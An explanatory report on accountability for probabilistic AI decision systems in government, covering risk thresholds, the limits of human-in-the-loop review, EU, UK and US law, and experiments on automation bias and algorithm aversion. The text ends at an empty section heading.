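# Accountability for Probabilistic AI Systems in Public Administration When Human Oversight Is Not Enough

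## Probabilistic systems in government and the human reviewer

A probabilistic decision system is a computer system that produces an estimate or a generated answer and will be wrong in some cases even when it works as designed. Public bodies use such systems to help decide who receives a benefit, which businesses to inspect, which visa applications need a closer look and who gets bail. The usual way to control these systems is human oversight, popularly called a "human in the loop". An official, the reviewer, judges an individual output when the agency uses it and may override the system's recommendation. Institutional oversight instead controls the system as a whole, through rules, evidence, audits and public approval. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a survey of 41 policies, describes human oversight as a centrepiece of regulation worldwide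 and argues that institutional oversight should be the main mechanism instead.

Government use of AI is growing fast. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in the government's inventory for 2025 and labelled 445 of them "high-impact", according to official figures cited in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). The label applies when an AI system's output is the principal basis for an outcome, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), so it covers more than decisions about entitlement. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 high-impact uses, and Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) lists among them a tool that summarises clinical data and a voice robot for call centres. At the Social Security Administration, 17 uses, about half of those it listed, support service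 delivery and benefits processing.

These totals are rough because agencies report on themselves, the Pentagon and the intelligence services are exempt, and nearly 60% of the uses whose stage is known had not moved beyond a pilot. Government Executive puts growth at 105% in a year and Brookings at 69%, because they start from different totals for 2024. In the Netherlands, public bodies had published 1,450 descriptions of algorithms by 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 the previous July, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). That count includes software that is not probabilistic, such as a decision tree, built from business rules, that helps a health inspectorate decide which new care providers to look at first.

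### One claim, three systems

Suppose a woman who cleans offices applies for income support. Her hours change from week to week, and she has just declared last month's pay.

The simplest software compares an applicant's pay with a limit written into the code. If the limit is 1,400 euros, anyone who earns less qualifies, and the same figures always produce the same answer. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) calls such systems hand-coded and gives the benefits platforms of Florida and Texas as examples. When those platforms failed, it was typically because a rule was coded wrongly or the software distorted the policy. Correctly coded rules can also do harm. For example, a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment looks neutral but may exclude women on maternity leave.

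Agencies use risk scores to identify which claims probably contain an overpayment, because nobody can write a rule for that. Developers fit a model to past claims whose outcomes they know, and the computer gives each feature, such as irregular hours or a recent change of address, a weight based on its association with overpayments. The model then gives a new claim a score, perhaps 20%. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania is a real system of this kind, which scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Experts can inspect its weights, but they can't usefully do this with a deep neural network, so auditors have to test how the model behaves instead.

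Now suppose the caseworker gives the same file to a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and asks whether the woman qualifies. Developers train such a model on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it generates an answer piece by piece from the likely continuations. The caseworker gets a fluent paragraph, probably with reasons. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that those reasons may not reflect the real basis of the answer. Fluency makes them easy to believe. As an example of what can go wrong, they cite New York City's MyCity chatbot, which was supposed to guide business owners through local rules but wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. AI agents, which carry out a series of actions, are usually built on a model of this kind.

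Some of the uncertainty comes from the case itself, because the file doesn't show whether the woman has forgotten to declare a payment, and better software would not change that. The model can also be wrong. Its developers may have had few past claims from cleaners, or the records may show overpayments only where investigators happened to look. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, describes how such errors can reinforce themselves in policing: a wrong prediction of high crime brings more patrols to an area, the patrols make more arrests, and the arrests become new training data that confirm the prediction.

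A language model can give different answers to the same question about the same file, because the software usually picks each piece of text partly at random. It may produce "eligible" on one run and "probably not eligible" on the next. Operators can reduce the randomness, but a consistent answer may still be wrong. A risk score normally stays the same unless someone changes the model or the file. A fixed rule involves no estimate, though someone may have entered false facts into it.

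### Scores, thresholds and errors

A score of 20% has no effect until the agency picks a threshold, the value above which it acts. Suppose that 100 claims each have a score of 20%, and that 20 of them contain an overpayment. The scores are then calibrated, meaning they match the actual frequency of overpayments. With a threshold of 15%, investigators open all 100 files, including those of 80 people who were paid correctly. Those 80 are false positives, cases where the agency acted but should not have. If the software gives the same scores but the threshold is 30%, investigators open none of the files and miss all 20 overpayments. Those are false negatives, cases where the agency should have acted but did not.

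*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) points out that trying to catch more of the true cases will typically also raise more false alarms. When an agency sets the threshold, it is therefore deciding which mistakes the public should bear, and it cannot make that decision from statistics alone.

Calibration is also a weaker property than it sounds. If one claim in five nationwide contains an overpayment, a program that gives every claimant a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated but useless. An accurate average can also hide differences between groups. Suppose that 50 of 100 claimants are self-employed, and that 15 of their claims contain overpayments, against 5 among the other 50. The 20% figure is right overall, but it should be 30% for the self-employed and 10% for everyone else. An auditor therefore needs the system's error profile, meaning how often it errs, in which direction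 and for which groups. The natural comparison is the human baseline, which is the error profile of officials who decide the same cases without the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls an inference "a guess with an error rate". An official's hunch is also a guess with an error rate, though often nobody has measured it.

### Accountability and the appeal of a reviewer

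Busuioc uses Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relation in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the woman's case, the actor is the benefits agency, and the forum might be a court, an ombudsman, a parliamentary committee or an audit body. The forum needs first information about what happened, then an explanation, and finally a means of imposing a sanction or obtaining redress. Publishing the code would supply some information but neither of the other two. Accountability differs from legitimacy, which concerns whether a public body is entitled to decide in this way at all, and from perceived legitimacy, which is whether people believe that it is.

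Software can't be the accountable actor. Busuioc places responsibility with the people who build, buy and use it, and notes that most public-sector algorithms inform an official's decision rather than replace it. A proper account of such a decision explains both how the system arrived at its output and what the official then did with it. Either part can be missing. Brookings observes that administrators can trace an odd result from an ordinary database query step by step, but may find it hard to explain or even reproduce an AI system's reasons for suggesting that an agency deny a benefit. The paperwork for more than 85% of the high-impact AI uses that US agencies had deployed in 2025 also lacked some of the required information about measures against risk.

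A human reviewer looks like an obvious remedy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the idea to three fields. In aviation, the person in the loop was there to prevent harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, to authorise grave actions; and in machine learning, to supply feedback for further training. Governments adopted the phrase "human in the loop" along with hopes from all three fields. Several legal systems now require a human in the loop for some decisions.

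Human review is meant, in part, to catch errors. *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the UK public sector, includes a participant's account of a social worker who had Microsoft's Copilot summarise an assessment and found that the summary did not match it at all. The participant said that the client might not have received the right care plan if the social worker had not read the summary. This is a single second-hand account, but it shows that review can work when the reviewer has a document that contains the correct answer. A reviewer who looks at a risk score of 20% has no such document, because the score describes many similar people and nothing in one person's file can show it to be false.

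Human review is also meant to ensure attention to the individual. A system may apply its criteria correctly and still miss what matters in a particular person's case. The participant in *Fault Lines* who told the social worker's story also wanted people to stay involved because they understand others' circumstances. Crootof and colleagues distinguish between tailoring a decision to the situation, which makes it more accurate, and protecting the dignity of the person affected, which has value even if the decision stays the same.

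Human review also carries the hope that a named person will answer for the result. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, concedes that this made sense when software flagged a risk or ranked some options and an official visibly decided. He objects that the reviewer now often comes at the end of a chain, after others have settled what the system should optimise, which data it uses and which trade-offs it makes. A signature at that point identifies a person but not the decision that mattered. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the US Navy destroyer *John McCain*, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards. The Navy charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of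 the same system across its destroyers.

Crootof and colleagues count nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind for a human in the loop. The person may correct errors, give reasons, protect dignity, bear responsibility, serve as a backup in an emergency, slow the process down, help the public deal with the system, stand in for human values or keep a job. Some of these roles have nothing to do with accuracy, and a lawmaker might reasonably want a slower or less accurate process for the sake of another value. But lawmakers rarely state which role they intend, and unless they do, nobody can test whether the reviewer fulfils it.

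### In, on and over the loop

The reviewer's position in the process matters as much as the reviewer's purpose. Darapaneni and colleagues use a common division into three positions. A person in the loop approves each decision. In the benefits agency, this officer must sign before an investigation of the woman can begin. A person on the loop monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases. At the agency, investigations start automatically while this officer watches on a screen and can stop hers. A person over the loop sets the system's aims and reviews the totals. At the agency, this is a manager who sets the threshold and reads the monthly figures but never sees the woman's name. The manager may also order a bulk audit, in which staff carefully decide a random sample of cases afresh to estimate the quality of all the decisions.

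Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a sharper test based on what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop if no decision is made, and on the loop if the decision goes ahead anyway. An officer whose signature is compulsory is therefore in the loop, however routinely they sign, while one who can only veto a decision within an hour is on the loop. A weekly check can still save the woman from a wrongful investigation if the agency holds its letters until the check is over, but once the letters have gone out, it can only improve later decisions. Baum and Laux count review after the fact, and limits that people set in advance, as forms of being on the loop, so their terms don't exactly match the three-way division. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* also use the term "human-in-command", alongside in and on the loop.

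Each position has a typical weakness. Reviewers who must approve every case start rubber-stamping when there are too many, partly through automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output despite reasons to doubt it. Those who monitor the system lose vigilance, and those who read totals notice harm to individuals late. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend layered oversight, with personal approval only where the stakes are high or the person affected is vulnerable. This requires some form of deferral, in which the system withholds a decision until someone has gathered more facts or a person can decide.

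None of these labels shows that the person improves decisions. Baum and Laux stress that a reviewer also needs ability, information and authority. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that "human in the loop" mostly serves to make a system sound safe, much as "greenwashing" makes a product sound environmentally friendly. Their criticism is fair when an agency offers the phrase in place of evidence, but it doesn't prove that reviewers are useless, because their effect has to be measured.

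Measuring a probabilistic system is difficult, however, because a reviewer sees one case at a time, and a single right or wrong output may not show whether the system is sound. If the fixed rule refuses the woman although her pay is below the limit and every fact in the file is correct, that one refusal proves that the code is wrong. But if she is investigated at a score of 20% and turns out to owe nothing, her case is no evidence of a fault, because 80 of every 100 people with her score should owe nothing. Finding an overpayment in her file would not have shown that the system works either. Where one claim in five contains an overpayment, an agency that chose files at random would also be right one time in five. A language model that answers her question correctly today may also get it wrong on the next run.

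## What the law requires of the human reviewer

Most laws on human oversight require a person to take part in a decision but don't specify what that person must do. Ben Green of the University of Michigan documented this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which reviews 41 documents that discuss human use or oversight of algorithms. Of these, 23 are laws or bills, eight are official guidance, and ten are manuals, policies or court rulings on two contested kinds of American risk assessment: the scores that criminal courts use and the Allegheny child-welfare tool. Green searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, followed leads in academic articles and news stories, and read each document for its central principle.

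Twenty documents, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Some forbid such decisions by default, while others, such as Brazil's, allow them but protect the people affected. Twelve expressly give people the right to have a human intervene afterwards. Another fourteen, including all ten on the American tools, stress the official's discretion. For example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score of the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they use their own discretion about it. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement, as Washington State does when its agencies use facial recognition for important decisions.

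These numbers come from one researcher's collection and don't measure how common each approach is worldwide. Eleven of the twenty laws on "solely" automated decisions are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a parallel EU directive for law enforcement, and nine national laws that implement the GDPR. More than half of the group therefore stems from a single EU legislative choice.

None of the seven documents that call for "meaningful" involvement defines it precisely. Green finds three elements in them: the reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree, must understand how the system works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the system's output. He objects that a restriction on "solely" automated decisions does not cover most of the systems people worry about, because an official already makes the final decision in those cases. The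 restriction also gives agencies a reason to add a token reviewer. The seriousness of this loophole depends on how courts read "solely", and the EU's highest court has read the rule broadly.

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts and explicit consent. The exception that matters most to public bodies covers decisions authorised by EU or national law that provides suitable safeguards.

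The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) and usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, an estimate of the probability that OQ would repay. OQ wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, but SCHUFA gave only a general outline and regarded itself as a supplier of information to lenders, who made the decisions. The open question was whether a score can be a "decision". As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, nobody seriously disputed that software had produced the score or that refusing credit is a significant matter.

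The Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's concern about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could say that it had merely done preparatory work, and the bank could not explain a score that it had not calculated. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people are protected even if they do not invoke it.

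The judgment applies most clearly to a public body when one organisation produces the score and another acts on it, such as when a benefits office receives risk scores from a tax authority or a contractor. It applies less clearly when an agency scores its own claimants, because the Court tied its reasoning to a situation with three parties. In that case, a court would probably ask whether the agency's own officer took a real part in the decision. European data protection regulators have long advised that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The judgment also gives no percentage for what counts as "draws strongly". An agency that follows the score in 99 cases out of 100 faces a serious legal risk, but the position of one that follows it in 70 is unclear.

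Article 22 may change. On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed on their position on a package of amendments to digital laws, including the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations come next, so the existing text still applies.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the reviewer's role more directly. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including many in benefits, policing and migration. It divides the duties for high-risk systems between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A benefits agency that buys its software is a deployer.

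Article 14 of the EU AI Act obliges the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act* (Kastanas and Pavlidis, 2025) explains that the reviewer must understand the system's workings and limits and be able to override, reverse or stop its results. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training, and authority" and support them. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use such a system. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) criticises the Act for giving too little detail on how a deployer should organise oversight and how long it should last.

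These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include most of those in public administration, now start on 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems intended for public authorities that are already in use before the duties start have until 2 August 2030 to comply. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

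Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias. A provider controls the screen and the instructions, but not the reviewer's workload, tiredness or training, all of which psychologists have linked to automation bias. The agency has much more influence over those factors, yet Article 26 doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles should be read together, so that an agency must also deal with the causes under its control. They call this reading plausible, but no court has tested it yet.

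They also argue that a warning in the user manual is not enough. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so they think someone has to check whether the warning worked. But the text mentions only awareness of automation bias, and a lighter caseload may reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it. A provider that tries too hard to counter the bias may also lead reviewers to reject good advice.

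Proving a breach would be hard. Awareness is a state of mind, and one can rarely tell from a single bad decision whether automation bias caused it. Often there is no agreed right answer to compare the decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software whose provider promises that the selection rate for any group will be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If the software selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men, the ratio is 75% and the provider has broken its promise. That doesn't settle whether the discrimination is unlawful, because courts have relied more on context than on such figures. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect that judges would rely on experts who study the conditions in which reviewers worked.

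A listed system is exempt from the high-risk duties under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only checks an assessment that a person has already completed. The provider decides whether its system qualifies. Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap here, since a tool that merely "supports" an official may still influence the official's decision. The gap is smaller for risk scores, because a listed system that profiles people cannot be exempt. The provider of an exempt system must still register it and document its reasoning, and national authorities can ask to see that document.

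An agency could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still breach the GDPR. The Act concerns how the provider and deployer set up oversight, whereas the SCHUFA test concerns what actually determined the result. A trained officer who has full authority and understands automation bias may still follow the score in almost every case.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new safeguards have been in force since 5 February 2026.

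Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The UK's data protection regulator had applied this test in guidance before it became law, warning that a "rubber-stamped" decision still counts as automated. Anyone who applies the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Profiling means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics, and risk scoring is one example. An agency that relies heavily on risk scores will therefore find it harder to show that its officers were meaningfully involved.

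Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that have significant effects and use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Such decisions require either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a basis in contract or law. The old general prohibition no longer applies to other personal data. An agency may automate a significant decision using such data if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data and provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, subject to Parliament's approval. They could therefore settle a question that the EU leaves mostly to regulators and courts.

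Public bodies in England also have an older duty to make reasonable inquiries before they decide, however much a human was involved. In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside*, reported in 1977, the House of Lords asked whether a minister had taken reasonable steps to obtain the information he needed to answer the right question. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* treats this duty as part of the general requirement that public decisions be rational. *AI in local decision making*, from the law firm Browne Jacobson, applies it to councils that use AI. It says a council may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where its key inputs came from, or how relevant and good they are. On this argument, an officer who relies on a risk score needs to know roughly what it measures, how often it is wrong and whether the data behind it are up to date.

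The Tameside argument is attractive because a token reviewer doesn't satisfy the duty to inquire if they know nothing about the score. But the duty is modest, since English courts generally let a public body decide how far to investigate and intervene only if no reasonable body would have stopped where it did. An officer who has read a short summary of the system's test results might well have done enough.

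The Court of Appeal took a stricter approach in 2020, when it ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, partly because the force had never tried to establish whether the software was biased by race or sex. Officers looked at each match before acting on it, but the judges did not accept that this met the force's duty under equality law, and remarked that people also make mistakes in identification.

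### The United States and the "principal basis" test

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety (Froude, 2026, *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*). The agency must then assess the system's impact, train its staff, offer the people affected an appeal and invite public comments. Its chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements.

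The memorandum presumes that certain kinds of tools are high-impact, but the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decided that several of its tools of those kinds were not, because staff did not fully rely on the output when they made decisions or acted. One is a surveillance tower on the border that detects moving objects, estimates whether they are likely to be people and alerts agents. According to DHS, the AI "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect. Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go.

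Both descriptions can be true, because they concern different decisions. An agent who arrives at the scene can see whether anyone is there and decide what to do, so the alert need not be a principal basis for an arrest. But it may be the only reason armed officers went there. Froude has the stronger argument about the decision to send them, provided that an encounter with armed officers is itself a significant effect. DHS's reasoning also fits poorly with the memorandum's wording, since "a principal basis" can be one of several and doesn't require full reliance.

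Froude also claims more broadly that nobody can judge independently after seeing an AI output, because its influence can't be undone. But every document in a file influences its reader, and if influence were enough, every tool an official consulted would be high-impact. The test in the memorandum is how much the output mattered, which is a factual question that DHS answered here about its own tools.

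### Decisions without a reviewer

German law explicitly allows some decisions to be made without a human reviewer. Since 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has permitted an authority to issue an administrative act fully automatically if a legal provision allows it and the law leaves no room for discretion or judgment. A separate rule for social benefits permits full automation where nothing about the case calls for an official, and requires the authority to consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would have missed. Tax law requires the software that selects risky returns to also send a sufficient number of randomly chosen cases to officials for a full check.

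Such statutes use the GDPR's exception for decisions that national law authorises. They suit calculations, such as working out a tax bill from declared income, better than predictions. A 20% risk of overpayment does not establish that an overpayment occurred, and deciding whether to act on it normally requires the discretion that section 35a excludes.

France's administrative code avoids arguments over the reviewer's role in a different way, by requiring agencies to tell people how an algorithm contributed to a decision about them. Kastanas and Pavlidis note that this duty applies even if the algorithm only assisted an official, so adding a reviewer doesn't remove it.

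### A signature or a review

Suppose the benefits agency in the earlier example suspends payments to anyone whose risk score for overpayment is above 35%. The woman who cleans offices has a score of 40%, so the software sends her a letter. In an EU country this is a solely automated decision with a serious effect, so the agency needs a law that authorises it and contains safeguards. In the UK the agency could make the same decision without a specific law if it used no sensitive data, but it would have to give her the four safeguards in Article 22C.

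The agency now adds an officer, who sees the woman's name, her score and a "confirm" button. He has to finish 300 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or one every 90 seconds. The woman gets the same letter for the same reason, but the agency can now say that a human made the decision. If that is right, Article 22 no longer applies in the EU, nor does Article 22C in the UK, and she loses the specific right to make a human look at her case, though she may still have an ordinary appeal against the suspension. An American federal agency could similarly argue that the score was no longer a principal basis for the decision, and so avoid the impact assessment. The AI Act is harder to avoid this way because, once its duties apply, the system will be high-risk with or without the officer, since it profiles people to decide about their benefits.

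A court that wanted to know whether the officer's review was real could look at several facts:

- how long he had each file open, and whether he opened the payslips or only the page with the score
- how many cases he had to finish in a day
- whether he could release a payment himself, or needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the score
- whether he knew what the score measured and how often it was wrong
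- whether he had any information besides the score, including the claimant's own explanation
- whether his written reasons mention anything particular to her case
- how often he and his colleagues depart from the system over many cases

Some of the facts that show who really made a decision come from the regulators' guidance on authority, competence and relevant data. Laux and Ruschemeier recommend time stamps and good records because, without them, almost nobody outside an agency can prove who really decided. The GDPR helps by making the agency responsible for demonstrating that it complies, which would be hard for an agency that kept no records of its officers' work.

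The rate at which officers depart from the system is the most useful evidence, but a court needs to know the system's error rate to interpret it. If the system is right 99% of the time, a careful officer will rarely disagree with it. In the woman's case, suppose that 100 claimants have a calibrated score of 40%, so 40 of them were overpaid and 60 were not. If the officer confirms all 100 suspensions, 60 correctly paid people lose their payments. Perhaps the payslips would have shown which claimants were paid correctly, and he didn't check them. Or perhaps nothing available to him could have shown this, in which case he had nothing to review. The agency might reply that the law allows it to suspend payments on a 40% suspicion. That could make the suspensions lawful, but it would mean that whoever set the threshold had made the decision before the officer saw the file.

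## Why reviewers miss the system's errors

A reviewer can improve a system's decisions only by overriding it in the right cases. Reviewers may instead follow wrong advice (automation bias) or reject advice that is better than their own judgment (algorithm aversion). The same officer can make both errors, accepting a wrong flag and suspending payments to a claimant who owes nothing, then dismissing a correct flag and clearing a claimant who does owe money.

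Some errors never reach the reviewer. If the software sends the officer only claims that score above 35%, the officer can't catch an overpayment in a claim that scores 10%. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system raised no alarm, from errors of commission, where they act on its wrong advice. The paper's experiment measures only errors of commission.

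### Following wrong advice and rejecting good advice

The experiment compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age from nine countries who had also attended university. Each participant saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, which could be wrong, and the participant could keep or change their answer.

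In the easier rounds, where the picture showed everything participants needed, members of the public switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. Those shares understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the public followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, after adjustment for age, sex, skill at the task and familiarity with AI. The cadets were no better at accepting good advice: they did not take up a correct answer from the AI in 44.4% of all their trials, compared with 45.1% for the public. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

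This is modest evidence that training helps against one of the two mistakes. The cadets knew more about AI and had courses on making decisions with it. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, a distinction the public hardly made. But the cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and statistical adjustment cannot remove that difference. The cadets were also not experts at identifying aircraft, so the result is weak evidence of how an official with twenty years of experience would respond.

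### Advice that fits what people already think

In experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in a public-sector setting. They gave Dutch participants a prediction of teachers' performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The first group did not follow the prediction more often than the second, which it should have done if people defer to machines as such. A second experiment produced the same result.

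The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. When they repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, they again found no automation bias, but they also found no selective adherence. The Netherlands had just had a scandal in which the tax authority, partly relying on a discriminatory risk model, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but a single experiment run after the scandal can't confirm it.

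The absence of automation bias means that wrong advice from an algorithm was no more persuasive than wrong advice from an expert. That is little help to a teacher who loses a job because of a bad prediction.

In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found a similar pattern among Dutch police officers using a mock predictive-policing system, who followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Such officers might well correct a faulty system when their intuition is sound, but they would also resist a fair one that contradicts a prejudice.

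*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would resist a system that might discriminate. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do two tasks. To simulate work, participants added up numbers for five minutes. To simulate repaying a loan, they invested borrowed money that tripled in value and decided how much to give back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

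In the main experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs and could earn more by choosing people who had done well. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair AI's grades and 477 saw the generic AI's grades. The researchers told the last group that their AI took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

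Despite the warning, professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, though they followed neither closely. Even when the grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

This weak influence still changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. With the fair AI that bias disappeared, and with the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, it became a bias against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality, and choices made with the generic AI put Italians at a disadvantage.

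Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and that they overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. The low rate of agreement supports the first conclusion. The second is less clear, because personal preferences influenced choices about as much without an AI as with either version. Agencies should worry more that reviewers can reject much of a system's advice and still pass on its bias, which means a high override rate does not prove that the review protects anyone.

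### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a careful expert can go wrong by counting evidence that the system has already used. Suppose that one claim in five contains an overpayment, which makes the odds 1 to 4, and that irregular hours are 8/3 times as common among overpaid claimants as among others. Irregular hours then raise the odds to 2 to 3, a probability of 40%, which is the score the system gives a cleaner who works such hours. The officer reviewing her claim sees the irregular hours on her payslips and becomes more suspicious. If he treats them as new evidence, he in effect multiplies the odds by 8/3 again and arrives at 16 to 9, or 64%, although nothing in the file justifies the increase.

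In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five senior specialists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident and made them worse when it was unsure. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their diagnoses.

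Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that people whose only mistake is giving good advice too little weight still gain from having it, while people who double-count the evidence they share with the system can do worse with the advice than without it. The harm from double-counting depends on how much evidence they share, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that ignoring the overlap does no harm when the person and the system share no evidence.

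Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model how double-counting and distrust interact. They define λ as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and β as the weight the person gives to the AI, with 1 meaning no discount. If the person ignores the overlap completely, a more capable AI can reduce accuracy once λ exceeds 1 − β/2. This threshold is 50% with full trust and about 86% with a β of 0.285, so distrust partly protects people who double-count.

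The 0.285 estimate comes from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from a language model. This help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points. But the stronger of the two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was more accurate alone than when a person made the final decision, largely because people gave its advice so little weight.

### When errors are rare

Reviewers also become less watchful when a system is nearly always right. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes older research in which people supervising automated machines missed more failures when the automation was more reliable, and became less alert over long periods of monitoring. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reports that people also made more errors with a decision aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

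*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examines how people oversee AI agents on tasks such as writing code. Participants were more likely to notice a hidden defect right after a visible failure, but this effect shrank if the agent did something correctly in between. One participant, who had failed a task that seemed to have gone well, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked later work more thoroughly.

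When errors are rare, even a reviewer whose attention never slips can introduce more errors than she corrects. Suppose she recognises 80% of the system's errors but also mistakes 5% of its correct outputs for errors. If 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, she corrects 160 and spoils 40, so the number of errors falls from 200 to 80. If only 10 are wrong, she corrects 8 and spoils about 50, so the number rises from 10 to about 52. She could override the system less often, but then she would miss more of its errors.

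### When people and AI do better together

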